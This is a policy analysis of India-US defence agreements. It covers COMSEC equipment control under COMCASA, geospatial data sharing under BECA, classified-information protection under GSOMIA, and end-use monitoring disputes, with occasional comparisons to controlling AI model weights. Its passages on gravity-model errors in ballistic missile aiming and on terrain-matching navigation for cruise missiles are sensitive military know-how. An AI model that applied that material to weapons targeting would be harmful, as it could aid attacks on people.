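The encryption equipment that COMCASA allows the United States to supply may stay in India for decades, whereas the fuel traded under LEMOA is gone once an aircraft burns it. Anyone who stole a working set could listen to the forces that use it, so American officials control the equipment much more closely than fuel or spare parts.

Encrypted radio communication requires a device and a key. The device contains the method for scrambling messages, and the key is a long secret number that determines how it scrambles them. Two radios can decode each other's messages only if their keys match. Armed forces change keys often, so a stolen key soon stops working on new messages. Communications security, or COMSEC, covers the devices, the keys and the rules for guarding both. A device without a key is unclassified but still controlled, according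 to DSCA's *Command, Control, Communications, Computer, Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (C4ISR) and Communications Security* (2020), a policy memorandum on arms sales.

India probably borrows these devices rather than owning them. When the US government sells encryption equipment to a country outside NATO, other than Australia or New Zealand, DSCA requires a standard clause in the contract. Under this clause, the buyer pays, but the United States keeps legal title and may recall the equipment at any time without a refund. The clause calls the purchase one of "COMSEC services rather than COMSEC products". NATO members, Australia and New Zealand own what they buy, and their standard clause doesn't provide for recall. The general rule puts Japan and South Korea in the same group as India, even though they are treaty allies.

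These are general American rules. Applying them to India is an inference, because COMCASA's secret text could make exceptions.

### How a radio reaches India and how the United States can take it back

Suppose the Indian Navy wants an American encrypted radio for a patrol aircraft. The United States requires a communications security agreement for such equipment, and COMCASA meets that requirement. According to Rosen and Jackson, such agreements also cover message formats and can let each military use the other's communications systems, including satellites. Many of the terms are in annexes, which the two governments can include or leave out to suit their relationship.

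Signing COMCASA does not release any equipment. A 1993 memorandum requires the United States and South Korea to agree on a further memorandum before the United States releases specific COMSEC equipment through an arms sale, according to *International Agreements*, a regulation of US Forces Korea. India may have a similar arrangement. In ThePrint's *India, US sign landmark military communications secrecy pact at historic meeting*, an Indian official called COMCASA "platform-specific", which could mean that each type of aircraft or ship needs its own approval, or only that the agreement covers equipment for American-made aircraft.

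The United States approves the release of a device in two stages, normally after an American regional command has shown that it needs to communicate securely with India. First, the Committee on National Security Systems, which brings together several US agencies, can grant a release in principle, which allows American officials to discuss the equipment with India in detail. Second, a release in specific authorises named devices in a fixed quantity. Under the current manual, DSCA can waive the limit on quantity for a few common items in American-made weapons if the country already has a general release for them. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking and codemaking agency, chooses which device meets the need. India cannot avoid this process by buying from the manufacturer, because only Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand may buy selected COMSEC products directly.

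The manual also requires buyers such as India to request a dedicated facility for the equipment and two custodians accredited by the United States. A custodian manages a COMSEC account, a register of every device and key the holder has received, and signs for whatever is added or removed. DSCA's memorandum makes "U.S. COMSEC custodians", funded through the arms sales, responsible for monitoring equipment in countries such as India. This suggests that some custodians are Americans. The terms Indian officials announced did not mention custodians, so it is unclear whether any Americans do this work in India.

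One custodian ships the radio to another, normally with no key in it. The sender must not mark the package as encryption equipment, and addresses it to an office rather than a person. The sender also tells the Indian custodian about the shipment in advance, so that both will notice if it is late. The Indian custodian must sign a form and return the form within 48 hours of receiving the package. The keys come separately. A custodian normally copies them onto a handheld device called a key loader, which the crew plugs into the radio.

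The standard clause allows only keys that the United States has produced, and India may use the radio only for purposes that the United States has validated or endorsed. Talking to an American destroyer would presumably qualify, but an Indian operation without American involvement might not. Indian technicians may do basic maintenance, but they need the NSA's written consent to do more or to receive information about repairs. This protects the device's design but makes it harder for India to check that the device does only what the Americans say it does.

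American representatives can ask to see the devices and India's inventory records. Under the clause, this check is not an audit of the account and does not include the keys. The clause also refers buyers to two allied manuals on accounting for and safeguarding COMSEC material. In ordinary COMSEC practice, a custodian reports a missing device or key, and the authority that makes the keys replaces any that the loss may have exposed. The new keys protect later messages, but an enemy who had recorded earlier messages could still read them with the stolen key. An inventory is also much more likely to reveal a missing device than a copied key.

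The United States can end India's use of the radio in two ways. It can recall the device, but India would have to hand it over. It can also stop supplying keys, which doesn't require India's cooperation. Once the last keys expired, the radio could no longer join an American network, even if it stayed in the aircraft. Withholding keys is the strongest control in the system, but it has no direct equivalent for AI model weights, which keep working without new keys. Old devices must eventually go back through the US government to a facility that the NSA has approved to destroy them.

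### The P-8I before and after COMCASA

The P-8I is the Indian version of the P-8, Boeing's submarine-hunting patrol aircraft. Livefist, an Indian defence news site, reports in *With New P-8I Deal, Indian Navy Could Get Advanced U.S. Tech* that India ordered eight in January 2009 and four more in 2016, all without the restricted American communications equipment.

The missing data links mattered most when Indian crews worked with Americans. With Link 16, an aircraft that finds a submarine can send the submarine's position directly to the screens of other aircraft and ships. Without it, the crew has to read out the position over the radio, and anyone on the frequency may be able to hear if the crew lacks secure voice equipment. The submarine keeps moving during the delay, so a ship could fail to find it.

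The Indian Navy had secure communications of its own. Naval Technology reported that the state-owned company Bharat Electronics supplied Boeing with Data Link II, which exchanges data between Indian aircraft, ships and shore bases in real time. Livefist found that Indian-made systems also replaced the American ones for encrypted voice and for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. An aircraft could therefore serve India well on its own patrols but still work poorly with an American destroyer, which helps to explain why Indians disagreed about how much the missing equipment mattered. P. K. Ghosh, the retired naval officer who opposed COMCASA, thought its absence was unlikely to hamper the aircraft in general, while a defence official told The Hindu in 2018 that the P-8Is were "currently operating at limited capacity".

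| Function | On the P-8Is as India first received them | Reported after COMCASA |
|---|---|---|
| Secure voice | Indian-made encryption | American radios on offer, including one like the AN/ARC-222 |
| Identifying friendly aircraft | Indian-made system | American encryption unit for the transponder on offer |
| Sharing the tactical picture | Data Link II, without Link 11 or Link 16 | Secure data link used in an exercise with the US Navy |

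Livefist reported that under COMCASA the United States was now willing to supply the equipment it had held back from the aircraft, and that the Indian Navy could choose from a list of five items if it wanted them. At least some of the aircraft did gain a secure data link. Indian P-8Is used one during an anti-submarine exercise with the destroyer USS Spruance, according to *US And Indian Navy Conduct Anti-Submarine Exercise Using New Secure Link*, an article in the Indian magazine Swarajya. Either Link 11 or Link 16 would fit that description.

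In 2019, Swarajya, citing the Economic Times, reported that the United States had activated secure GPS receivers, which are harder to fool with false signals, on some of the Indian air force's C-130J and C-17 transport aircraft. The report attributed this to COMCASA, but secure GPS receivers are not COMSEC equipment under DSCA's manual, and the Pentagon's chief information officer decides whether to release them. COMCASA may have made that decision politically easier, but it was probably not the only approval India needed.

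India has also kept its own communications systems. In February 2020, after COMCASA was in force, it agreed to buy 24 MH-60R naval helicopters from the United States. ThePrint reported that the navy was using an Indian-made radio on them, as part of the same Indian data link network. This is good evidence that signing did not force India to use American communications everywhere, as some had feared. Some Indian crews may therefore need two sets of equipment, one for communicating with their own fleet and one for communicating with the Americans.

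When Boeing delivered India's twelfth P-8I in February 2022, Washington had approved the sale of six more for $2.42 billion, but no contract had been announced, according to Giovanzanti in *India receives 12th P-8I Neptune MMA*. The U.S. and Indian navies' P-8 crews have continued to train together, including near Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, where they flew as a combined detachment, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet. This training does not by itself show how much restricted equipment the Indian aircraft now carry.

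### CENTRIXS and what each country sees

COMCASA also gave India regular access to the Combined Enterprise Regional Information Exchange System (CENTRIXS), which the United States runs for its military partners. CENTRIXS is a group of separate networks, called enclaves, that ships can use to exchange text messages and web pages. Before 2018, Indian warships joined only during exercises, using portable sets lent by the Americans, which ThePrint called "talk boxes".

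FORCE's *Indian-US Navies set up First Secure Communications Link* reported that a new link would permanently connect India's naval headquarters to the American naval commands responsible for the Pacific and the Middle East. Indian officers expected it to save effort, because the US Navy has many ships and aircraft in the region and could tell India about vessels that India would otherwise have to find on its own.

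Even with a permanent connection, India does not see everything the Americans know. An officer told The Hindu that both sides must verify codes or keys before India can communicate or access information. American officials must also approve the disclosure of any classified data before it goes onto a network shared with partners. Rosen and Jackson write that the NSA negotiates separate agreements for access to secure networks, so India's connection may rely on more than COMCASA.

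The United States can put a filter, called a cross-domain solution, between two networks with different levels of secrecy. It passes only the messages that its rules allow and blocks malicious files. The NSA must test and certify any filter that the United States supplies to a partner.

In this hypothetical example, India and Pakistan both receive American data on ships in the Arabian Sea, and an Indian frigate is sending its position to the Americans.

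| Vessel | American network | Feed to India | Feed to Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| American destroyer | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Chinese submarine | Shown | Shown | Blocked |
| Indian frigate | Shown | Shown | Blocked |
| Pakistani frigate | Shown | Blocked | Shown |

The filters hide India's position from Pakistan and Pakistan's from India, but the United States sees all four vessels and decides what each partner receives.

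### The surveillance objection

Many Indian critics feared that American equipment would let Washington track Indian ships. The analyst Darshana Baruah, whom Rosen and Jackson quote, described a worry that the United States could monitor Indian communications in a crisis with Pakistan, when Washington might be neutral or even opposed to India. Rosen and Jackson reply that such agreements do not require India to send any data. If India wanted to hide its movements, it could stop transmitting and receiving on the affected links.

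This answer works well for ordinary patrols, but in a crisis India would have to give up the American picture of the area when it might need it most. India must also use American keys, and the US can keep copies of them, so India should assume that the Americans can read any message it sends with one. India can avoid most of this risk by keeping its own operations on Indian systems, which the American limits on use would also encourage. The US Navy may be able to find Indian ships with satellites and patrol aircraft anyway, so COMCASA adds to existing American surveillance.

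Some in the Indian military had a more specific fear, that data might leak to Pakistan, which the United States had supplied with F-16 fighters. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, said it had adequate firewalls. Rosen and Jackson say the United States can keep the two countries' feeds apart. They base this on a conversation with one former American defence official, but DSCA's rules on filters support the claim that it is technically possible. However, a filter only carries out the policy that American officials choose. It could not stop an official from deciding to warn Pakistan about an Indian ship, or from passing on the information some other way.

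Critics also suspected that the equipment would give the US Navy a way into India's own secure networks, a possibility that Rosen and Jackson do not discuss. The risk depends largely on how India connects the equipment. A permanent terminal that exchanges data with a ship's combat system is more dangerous than a stand-alone portable set on the bridge, which gives an intruder little to reach. A cross-domain filter would reduce the danger by blocking malicious files, but it would have been certified by the NSA, the kind of agency that the critics fear. India could test what passes between the systems, but if the standard clause applies, it could not freely study the American devices themselves.

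Of the objections, the one to inspections had the firmest basis in the American rules. ThePrint described the original American agreement as "intrusive" because it required American officials to install and inspect equipment at Indian military stations and on Indian ships and aircraft. Deccan Herald reported that Antony had opposed it for the same reason. The standard contract clause is somewhat milder because it requires India to make devices and records available but does not say where, so India could in principle bring them to a neutral place. India reportedly won a similar concession in 2009 on end-use monitoring, the American checks on exported weapons.

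### The Indian safeguards

Indian officials answered these concerns with the two promises they announced at the signing, that India's data would be shared only with its consent and that it would have uninterrupted access to the equipment. They also told The Hindu that each country would implement COMCASA consistently with the other's national security interests. A senior Indian naval officer later repeated to FORCE that the equipment would be available and working at all times. When reporters asked for details, the officials declined to give them because the text was confidential.

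The promise to seek India's consent addresses the fear about Pakistan better than the fear about Washington. It limits whom the Americans may tell, but as the officials described it, it does not stop them from collecting the data or using it themselves. India would also struggle to prove a breach. If Pakistan learned a ship's position, India might not be able to tell whether the Americans had leaked it or a Pakistani patrol aircraft had spotted the ship.

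The promise of uninterrupted access is harder to reconcile with the American rules. Under the standard clause, the United States can recall equipment at any time, and it also controls the supply of keys. COMCASA may override the clause for India. But the clause is part of each sales contract, so the contract for a particular radio could still allow a recall even if COMCASA promised access in general. The officials may also have meant only that the equipment would work normally while relations were good. The difference would matter most in a war that Washington opposed, when many Indians expected the United States to cut off supplies.

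Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which of these readings is right, whether American custodians work in India, or what India could do if the United States broke its promises. The subject does not seem to require this much secrecy, since the U.S. Department of State's *Defense communications* (2012) published the 2008 agreement with South Korea, which covers the same kind of equipment, along with its annexes. India may have wanted secrecy to avoid another political fight, or the United States may have wanted to stop other countries from asking for the same concessions.

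### An agreement with an end date

COMCASA came into force on signing, and Indian officials said it was valid for ten years. It would therefore end in September 2028 unless the two governments extend or replace it, or it renews automatically under its secret text.

COMCASA's ten-year term is twice the maximum that Section 2350f allows for exchanges of communications support. The agreement may therefore rely partly on other legal authority, or leave those exchanges to shorter arrangements.

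If COMCASA lapsed without a replacement, American rules would block new deliveries of encryption equipment to India. Equipment already there might not have to be returned at once, because DSCA's memorandum provides for monitoring COMSEC products in countries without such an agreement. It assigns this monitoring to American security cooperation staff instead of COMSEC custodians. But India would depend on Washington's willingness to keep sending keys. Pakistan may be a precedent, since ThePrint reported that the country had similar arrangements with the United States for ten years.

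The two governments seem to want to keep cooperating, as their 2025 defence framework calls for better secure communications. But if more Indian forces have come to rely on American links, India will negotiate from a weaker position than it did in 2018. Its best protection is probably the equipment it built when it could not get American equipment. As long as Indian aircraft can reach Indian ships through Data Link II, they could still communicate with their own fleet if India lost the American keys, though not with the US Navy.

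## BECA: sharing maps and geospatial data

Under BECA, the United States can give India copies of maps and other geospatial data, meaning information tied to places on the Earth. It has no sure way of getting the copies back, and they remain usable, unlike an encrypted radio, which loses access to the American network once its keys expire. Of the three agreements, BECA therefore comes closest to the problem of sharing digital files such as AI model weights.

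### What the data are for

According to Breaking Defense's *NGA looking for commercial data to update intel on North Korea* (2024), the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) counts elevation, coordinates, place names, and gravity and magnetic measurements among its "foundational data". Commanders plan operations and aim weapons using products made from this data and from imagery.

Nautical charts show depths and hazards, and aeronautical charts show airfields and obstacles. Navigators use magnetic data to correct compass readings, because the gap between magnetic and true north varies from place to place. Geodetic data give the exact positions of points in a shared coordinate system. Two maps that use different systems can give the same latitude and longitude to spots hundreds of metres apart, which is dangerous if one army passes a target's coordinates to another.

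Gravity data matter most to missiles and submarines that navigate without satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. They carry accelerometers, which measure changes in motion, and a computer that adds up these changes to work out position. Accelerometers cannot sense gravity, so the computer has to take gravity's pull from a stored model. Mountains and dense rock pull slightly sideways, and a crude model leaves that out.

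Suppose that near a ballistic missile's launch site gravity points 10 arcseconds, about three-thousandths of a degree, away from the direction in the model. The sideways pull is about 0.0005 metres per second squared. Over an engine burn of 100 seconds, it gives the missile a sideways speed of 0.05 metres per second that the computer does not account for. If the missile coasts for another 1,000 seconds, it lands roughly 50 metres off target. The real error would be smaller, because the disturbance weakens as the missile climbs. An error of that size could make a conventional warhead miss a bunker, though it hardly matters for a nuclear warhead aimed at a city.

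Terrain data help low-flying cruise missiles navigate. The missile measures the height of the ground beneath it and looks for the same pattern of heights in a stored map. In this invented example, it has taken four readings.

| Path | Ground heights at four points (metres) | Total difference from the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's readings | 410, 455, 520, 480 | |
| 1 km west of the planned route | 430, 430, 470, 500 | 115 |
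| Planned route | 400, 480, 505, 450 | 80 |
| 1 km east of the planned route | 412, 453, 521, 478 | 7 |

The eastern path fits best, so the missile steers west. If the stored heights were wrong, it might steer the wrong way or find no match.

An unnamed Indian defence official told Defense News that BECA would make India's drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles more accurate. Paul expects ballistic missiles aimed at Chinese military installations near the border to become significantly more accurate. Both claims are physically plausible, but the benefit depends on which data the United States releases and for which places.

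India also stood to gain in ways less directly tied to combat. Rosen and Jackson list access to the NGA's geospatial information bank, exchanges between experts, and places at the agency's training college.

### From request to delivery

Rosen and Jackson used South Korea's 2010 mapping agreement to predict the terms of India's secret text. They expected it to allow reciprocal, royalty-free exchanges for defence, peacekeeping or humanitarian purposes, and to forbid commercial use and transfers to third parties. Two official publications print other US agreements in full. Likumi.lv has the 2004 agreement with Latvia, *Basic Exchange and Cooperative Agreement*, and BGBl. has the one with Austria, *Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement* (2009). Their terms match the Korean ones closely enough to support Rosen's view that the agreements follow a template.

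If the Indian defence ministry wanted detailed ground heights for part of Tibet, it would first need an implementing arrangement with the NGA. In the Latvian agreement, two annexes serve this purpose, one for maps and one for geodetic and geophysical data. Their appendices specify particular map series and the number of copies.

Some items are then shared automatically. The NGA sends Latvia basic elevation data for Latvian territory, and will consider sending more detailed data if the Pentagon authorises the release. For most items outside the lists, each side decides "at its sole discretion" whether to meet a request. Under those terms, the NGA could turn down India's request for data on Tibet without giving a reason.

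If the NGA agreed, it would mark the data with any limits on distribution and send them on a disc or over the internet, with a list of the contents. The sender pays for shipping. Under both agreements, the two sides try to avoid cash payments and check every year that the exchange is fair. The Austrian agreement calls for "parity in the costs of cooperation", so India might have to offer something of its own.

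The Latvian terms allow use for "defense and government purposes", which is broad enough to include loading terrain data into a missile. But the supplier can attach restrictions to each delivery, and the recipient must obey them. The recipient may share the data with other government bodies and with contractors it has legally bound to protect the data. Sharing it with anyone else requires the supplier's written consent.

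The standard terms could be awkward for BrahMos, the cruise missile that India makes in a joint venture with Russia. Russian engineers would be third parties, so India could not show them American terrain data without permission. The Latvian agreement also requires written approval before anyone uses the data in a facility under an outsider's financial or managerial control. A similar rule for AI could keep shared files out of data centres run by a company from a third country.

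The Latvian ban on retransfer also covers products that incorporate the exchanged data. If India drew a new map from American elevation data, it would need consent to give that map to Vietnam. An AI model trained on the maps might also count as incorporating them, though the drafters probably didn't have that in mind in 2004.

The Latvian agreement lets the NGA pass Latvia's data to other members of a coalition as long as both countries are taking part in the operation. India might dislike such a general permission, which the Austrian agreement does not include.

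Enforcement is weaker than under the rules for encryption equipment. Each side must report an unauthorised disclosure immediately, but the supplier has no right to inspect or count the copies, so it would usually learn of a leak only if the recipient noticed and reported it. The parties settle disputes by consultation, and the Latvian text expressly rules out a tribunal. Either country can leave with about six months' notice. Both then keep the data they have received, except for items on loan, and must still follow the security and retransfer restrictions.

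The NGA protects software somewhat differently. Latvia needs the agency's written permission to reverse engineer or duplicate the mapping programs it supplies, and the NGA considers requests for source code case by case. So even in 2004 the agency distinguished between letting a partner run a program and letting the partner see how it worked.

### Does BECA cover classified intelligence?

News reports disagree about what India gets. Defense News described BECA as a pact for exchanging "classified geospatial intelligence". The Quint also called the information classified, but then listed charts, gravity data, and "commercial and other unclassified imagery". Paul gives nearly the same list, but also expects BECA to give India telephone intercepts, and says it lets the countries share highly classified information in real time. *U.S., India Sign New Defense Cooperation Agreement* (2020), an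 editorial from the US government's broadcaster VOA, says the pact covers maps and satellite imagery and does not mention classified information.

Much of the confusion probably comes from the word "intelligence". The Austrian agreement defines geospatial intelligence so broadly that it includes ordinary charts and relief maps, and it allows the two countries to exchange only "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but whose owner limits who may have it. The Latvian agreement bars classified information outright. A reporter who heard that India would receive restricted geospatial intelligence could easily have assumed it was classified.

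India's text may still go further than these two. The sentence authorising such exchanges in the U.S. Code's *Exchange of mapping, charting, and geomatics data with foreign countries* does not limit them to unclassified data. South Korea's signatories included its defence intelligence agency and part of its national intelligence service, which may have wanted more than maps. ThePrint described the imagery India would get as mostly unclassified, so some of it may be classified.

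The most likely division, based on the published agreements, is this:

| What the United States shares | Likely basis |
|---|---|
| Charts, terrain heights, gravity and magnetic data | BECA and an implementing arrangement |
| Commercial and other unclassified imagery | BECA, within any copyright or licence limits |
| Classified satellite images of Chinese positions | GSOMIA's protections and an American decision to disclose, perhaps with BECA as well |
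| Telephone intercepts | An intelligence channel, with GSOMIA protecting any classified military information |

Intercepts fall most clearly outside BECA, since neither published definition of geospatial information includes them. BECA may permit the exchange of classified images, but the standard text contains no rules for protecting secrets, so GSOMIA would have to provide those. The secure networks that COMCASA opened to India could carry the images. An American official could also declassify a picture, or buy a similar one from a commercial satellite company, and send it under BECA alone.

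This division also helps explain what Vikram Singh, an American specialist on South Asia, told the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2020) soon after the signing. Before BECA, he said, the United States had to go through "a careful process" to share satellite information on Tibet and western China, and now it could decide to share it in real time. By his account, BECA sped up an existing kind of sharing and left the decision to the United States.

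### The border crises

There is much less public evidence of BECA in use than of LEMOA, whose ship repairs are publicly visible. Singh was describing what the agreement made possible, not an exchange that had taken place. The best-known accounts of actual sharing concern India's two recent border crises with China.

The first crisis began in Ladakh in early May 2020, some weeks before the Galwan clash. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then headed American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that the United States had given India some information during the crisis, along with cold-weather clothing and other equipment. His on-the-record testimony is good evidence that the United States helped, but he did not specify the information or say when India received it. India signed BECA on 27 October 2020, more than five months into the standoff, so some or all of the information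 may have come by other routes.

The second crisis was a clash on 9 December 2022 near Tawang, in the north-eastern state of Arunachal Pradesh. In March 2023 U.S. News & World Report reported that the United States had given India satellite imagery and details of Chinese positions beforehand, which helped Indian troops prepare. The article relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokesman said he could not confirm it. The story is plausible, since both governments had reasons to share such information and to keep quiet about it. If true, it is the strongest known example of the help BECA's supporters promised. Even then, BECA may not have been the legal basis, because the United States could have shared classified images under GSOMIA.

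Neither episode is much evidence of how well India guards what it receives. A leak of map data might never become public, and the supplier might not find out either.

### Withheld data, altered data and data flowing out

If the US refused to share data, the harm to India would depend on the type of data. Terrain and gravity hardly change, so one delivery could serve India for decades, and the published agreements would let India keep the data even if relations broke down. But a picture of Chinese troops may be out of date within hours, so India risks becoming far more dependent on American imagery than on American terrain or gravity data.

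Buying pictures from private companies would not remove the risk, because a government can stop commercial satellite companies from photographing an area or selling the pictures. CENJOWS's *Seeing the Battlespace* (2026), a report from an Indian defence research centre, discusses the danger of this "shutter control" alongside BECA. It describes India as striving for "absolute technological sovereignty" and covers the country's planned surveillance satellites and its own satellite navigation system, NavIC. These would give India a fallback, much as Data Link II does for communications.

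Altered data would be harder to deal with than missing data, because India might rely on them without knowing. India could compare American maps of its territory with its own surveys, and check heights and positions in Tibet against its own or commercial satellite images. Gravity data would be harder to check, because satellites measure only broad variations. The fine detail requires surveys on the ground or from low-flying aircraft, which India cannot carry out in Tibet. But deliberate alteration seems much less likely than a refusal to share data. American forces might use the same maps when operating alongside Indian forces, and if India discovered the alteration, the other countries with American mapping agreements (Rosen and Jackson counted 57) would have reason to doubt the data they had received.

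India could also share data with the United States, and the Latvian agreement shows how unequal such an exchange can be. Latvia provides, on request, gravity data for all its land and territorial waters. In return, the NGA offers "releasable" gravity data for selected areas of open ocean, along with precise satellite orbits and geodetic positions. Latvia also gives the agency an official description of its borders and everything its military mapping service produces.

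India would have found terms like these hard to accept. The *Negative list* of the Survey of India, the national mapping agency, includes gravity data and all aerial photography, and reserves certain military maps and landing charts for the defence forces. An official description of India's borders would also be sensitive, since it has border disputes with China and Pakistan. Several bodies would have to agree on what to release. According to KSG India's *Agreement for geo-spatial co-operation*, the army's survey organisation holds the military's digital maps, a body within the Defence Space Agency handles satellite imagery, and the navy's hydrographic office publishes the charts.

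The discretion that lets Washington refuse India's requests would also let India withhold sensitive data, provided that BECA's annexes do not list that data for automatic delivery. India could share ocean charts, for example, but hold back gravity measurements from around its missile bases. If the United States insisted on parity, though, India might have to release more data to keep receiving the American data it wanted.

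## Guarding classified information and checking where it goes

GSOMIA, the 2002 agreement on classified military information, sets the rules for protecting any military secrets that India and the United States share, including classified satellite images. Buyers can also misuse equipment such as missiles, or pass it to someone else, years after the sale. American officials try to prevent this by checking equipment after delivery, which is called end-use monitoring.

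### How GSOMIA protects a secret

GSOMIA is not public either, according to Shukla (2021). Paul writes that it covers military information that the United States marks confidential, secret or top secret, and that India marks restricted, confidential, secret or top secret. The information may be spoken, written or electronic, or may be equipment or technical specifications. The United States has no "restricted" grade, so the two governments presumably had to agree on how American offices should handle Indian documents marked that way.

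In 2007 the United States and Japan signed an agreement on classified military information. Its text is public and is a useful guide to the other terms, though India may have negotiated something different.

Suppose the Pentagon gives the Indian Navy a secret report on how much noise a Chinese submarine makes. Under the Japanese terms, India would have to protect the report about as well as the United States does, and use it only for the purpose the Americans approved. Neither rank nor a security clearance would entitle an Indian admiral to read it unless the admiral's duties also required it, a condition known as need to know. India would need written American permission to show the report to anyone from a third country, including Russian advisers and the French engineers who work on its Scorpène submarines. If a copy went missing, India would have to tell the Americans immediately, investigate,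 and report what it had done to prevent another loss.

Most of these protections depend on the honesty and competence of the country that receives the secret. The Japanese agreement lets security officials visit each other's country to compare procedures, but these visits are much less thorough than an audit of every copy. If an officer photographed the report with a phone, the original would still be in the safe, and India might never discover the loss and report it.

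### Private companies and the Industrial Security Annex

For almost eighteen years, GSOMIA did not cover India's private companies. According to Shukla, it set rules for what the Pentagon shared with India's defence ministry and for what American defence firms shared with India's state-owned ones. This became a problem when India adopted its "strategic partnership" policy, under which private Indian firms would build weapons with technology from foreign manufacturers.

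The gap probably exists because India's defence ministry can take responsibility for a breach at a state-owned company. It controls those companies, so it can vet and discipline their staff. To give the Americans the same assurance about a private company, the ministry would need some other power to inspect the premises and stop the owners from passing information on.

In 2018 the two defence ministers said they were ready to negotiate an addition to GSOMIA, the Industrial Security Annex, which the two governments signed in Washington in December 2019. The Hindu expected the annex to help American companies find private Indian partners for several large contracts, especially one for 114 fighter jets.

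The annex is secret too, but American arrangements of this kind usually work the same way. If an American company wanted to send secret radar drawings to a private manufacturer in Hyderabad, the US government would first have to approve the disclosure. The American official in charge of industrial security would then ask an Indian counterpart to confirm that the manufacturer is fit to hold secrets, that its building is secure, and that the engineers who will use the drawings have passed background checks. The drawings would travel by a route that both governments had approved. The manufacturer could show some of them to a subcontractor only if the subcontractor had its own clearances.

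The two officials with this job, called Designated Security Authorities, led a five-day meeting in New Delhi in the autumn of 2021. The Hindu reported that the two sides agreed in principle to set up a working group to align their policies. According to Shukla, the officials also visited some Indian companies to prepare for drawing up a roadmap. If they were still preparing a roadmap almost two years after the signing, private firms had probably received few American secrets under the annex by then.

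India has since updated its own rules. Rediff's *DPIIT Firms* reported in July 2025 that companies with industrial licences would have to comply with a new defence ministry security manual before starting production. The law firm Trilegal says the manual covers both state-owned and private companies. It puts highly classified and sensitive products in one category, and components and less sensitive products in another. A security manual from India's Department of Defence Production (2023) has chapters on computer security, subcontracting and visits by foreigners, and includes penalties for companies that ignore its guidelines. Such rules make it easier for an Indian official to vouch for a company, but following them does not entitle the company to American secrets.

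Two well-known industrial projects provide little evidence of how the annex works. In June 2023 General Electric signed an agreement to make 99 F414 fighter engines in India and, according to Paul, to transfer 80 per cent of the technology. Its partner, Hindustan Aeronautics, is state-owned, so GSOMIA already covered it. The second project, ship repair at Larsen & Toubro's private yard, has probably involved few secrets, though the annex would matter much more if the US Navy sent a destroyer there.

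Like GSOMIA, the annex protects classified information. This limits its relevance to AI, even though private companies own most of the leading models. The weights of a commercial model are a trade secret, and neither agreement would cover them unless the US government classified them.

### From "inspection" to "review"

A 1996 amendment to the Arms Export Control Act requires the US government to monitor the military equipment it exports. *Factsheet on U.S-India accord on end-use monitoring* (Chellaney, 2009) describes two programmes: the Pentagon's Golden Sentry, which covers equipment the US government sells, and the State Department's Blue Lantern, which covers equipment companies export under licence. The Commerce Department separately checks dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses.

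Some of these checks are mundane. The State Department's *Blue Lantern Level 3* (2007), a cable to the embassy in New Delhi, gave diplomats 45 days to check digital receiver systems that a company had exported to India. An earlier cable from the U.S. Embassy New Delhi (2006) describes a visit, apparently for a similar check, to a factory that coated lenses for the Indian military's surveillance devices. The diplomats noted that guards watched the factory 24 hours a day.

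Checks on major weapons were much more contentious, and until 2009 India negotiated the terms sale by sale. One difficult case involved three aircraft for India's leaders that were to carry an American system to defend against heat-seeking missiles. In May 2008 the American ambassador urged Defence Minister Antony to help settle the monitoring terms, according to the U.S. Embassy New Delhi's *Ambassador Pushes Indian Defense Minister for End-Use Monitoring Agreement*.

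The two sides initialled a text two weeks later. The U.S. Embassy New Delhi's *India, U.S. Initial End-Use Monitoring Agreement* (2008) reproduces it in full, a rare case where outsiders can read a security clause with India. The agreement calls for "joint consultations, to include an on-site security review" at least once a year, at either side's request and on a date that suits both. India's national security adviser, M. K. Narayanan, accepted the American draft without changes. He told the Americans that on-site inspections were still politically sensitive, and thanked them for their creative wording. Americans would still visit the site and look at the equipment, but the wording let Indian ministers deny that they had agreed to inspections.

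Both sides agreed that the aircraft deal would set no precedent. Little more than a year later, during Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's visit in July 2009, they announced a general understanding on monitoring, which takes up one sentence of the Embassy of India's *India-US Joint Statement*. In a parliamentary answer, the Rajya Sabha's *American experts inspecting defence equipments* (2009), junior foreign minister Preneet Kaur said that the two governments had signed "no blanket agreement" but had agreed on a clause to include in each future contract for equipment that India bought from the US government.

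The table compares her description with the 2008 text and with the standard clause that DSCA had drawn up for buyers in general.

| | Standard American clause | 2008 clause for the leaders' aircraft | 2009 clause, as Kaur described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the buyer accepts** | Inspections or physical inventories | Joint consultations with an on-site security review | Verification of specific equipment |
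| **Who sets the time** | The United States asks, and the two sides schedule it | Both sides agree on the date | Both sides agree on the date, time and place |
| **Records** | Buyer shows them on request | India makes them available | Not mentioned |
| **Scope** | Government sales generally | One contract | Future Indian purchases from the US government |

According to Kaur, India can reject any particular date or place for verification. She did not say what would happen if it kept refusing. India accepted that American law requires verification, so a permanent refusal would presumably put future sales at risk.

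### The dispute over Indian bases

Many Indians wanted to know whether American inspectors could enter Indian bases, but published accounts contradicted each other. The Indian newspaper DNA reported that they could. The American law firm Akin Gump wrote in *Landmark U.S.-India Agreement Signals Boon in Bilateral Defense Trade* that the arrangement excluded on-site inspection at military installations. Chellaney wrote that India planned to move American equipment somewhere less sensitive before each inspection.

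Abramson and Horner's *India, U.S. Agree on Defense Trade Monitoring* cited Indian press reports that India would choose the location of an inspection and could postpone it if the equipment was in use. A State Department official would not confirm this and said the two sides were still working out some details. Kaur's answer to parliament is the best evidence because she was describing the clause on the record. By her account, the clause left American access to Indian bases to be negotiated case by case.

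Checks at a neutral location work better for equipment that is easy to move, such as a transport aircraft, which an Indian crew can fly to another airfield for the day. But the strictest American checks also cover the building where the buyer keeps a weapon, and India cannot move a missile store to a place of its choosing. Under DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026), American officials must generally certify the storage site before they deliver such a weapon. If the general rule applies to India, India must let Americans into the store or do without the weapon.

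Some Indian officials objected to monitoring wherever it took place. Admiral Suresh Mehta, India's navy chief, said in 2008 that India paid for its equipment and that "What I do with it, is my thing". The same year, India's state auditor complained about the contract for the INS Jalashva, a second-hand American transport ship. The contract allowed inspections and restricted the ship's "offensive deployment". A senior official told the defence news site StratPost that the inspection teams would probably include American intelligence officers (*Indian irritation with end use monitoring*).

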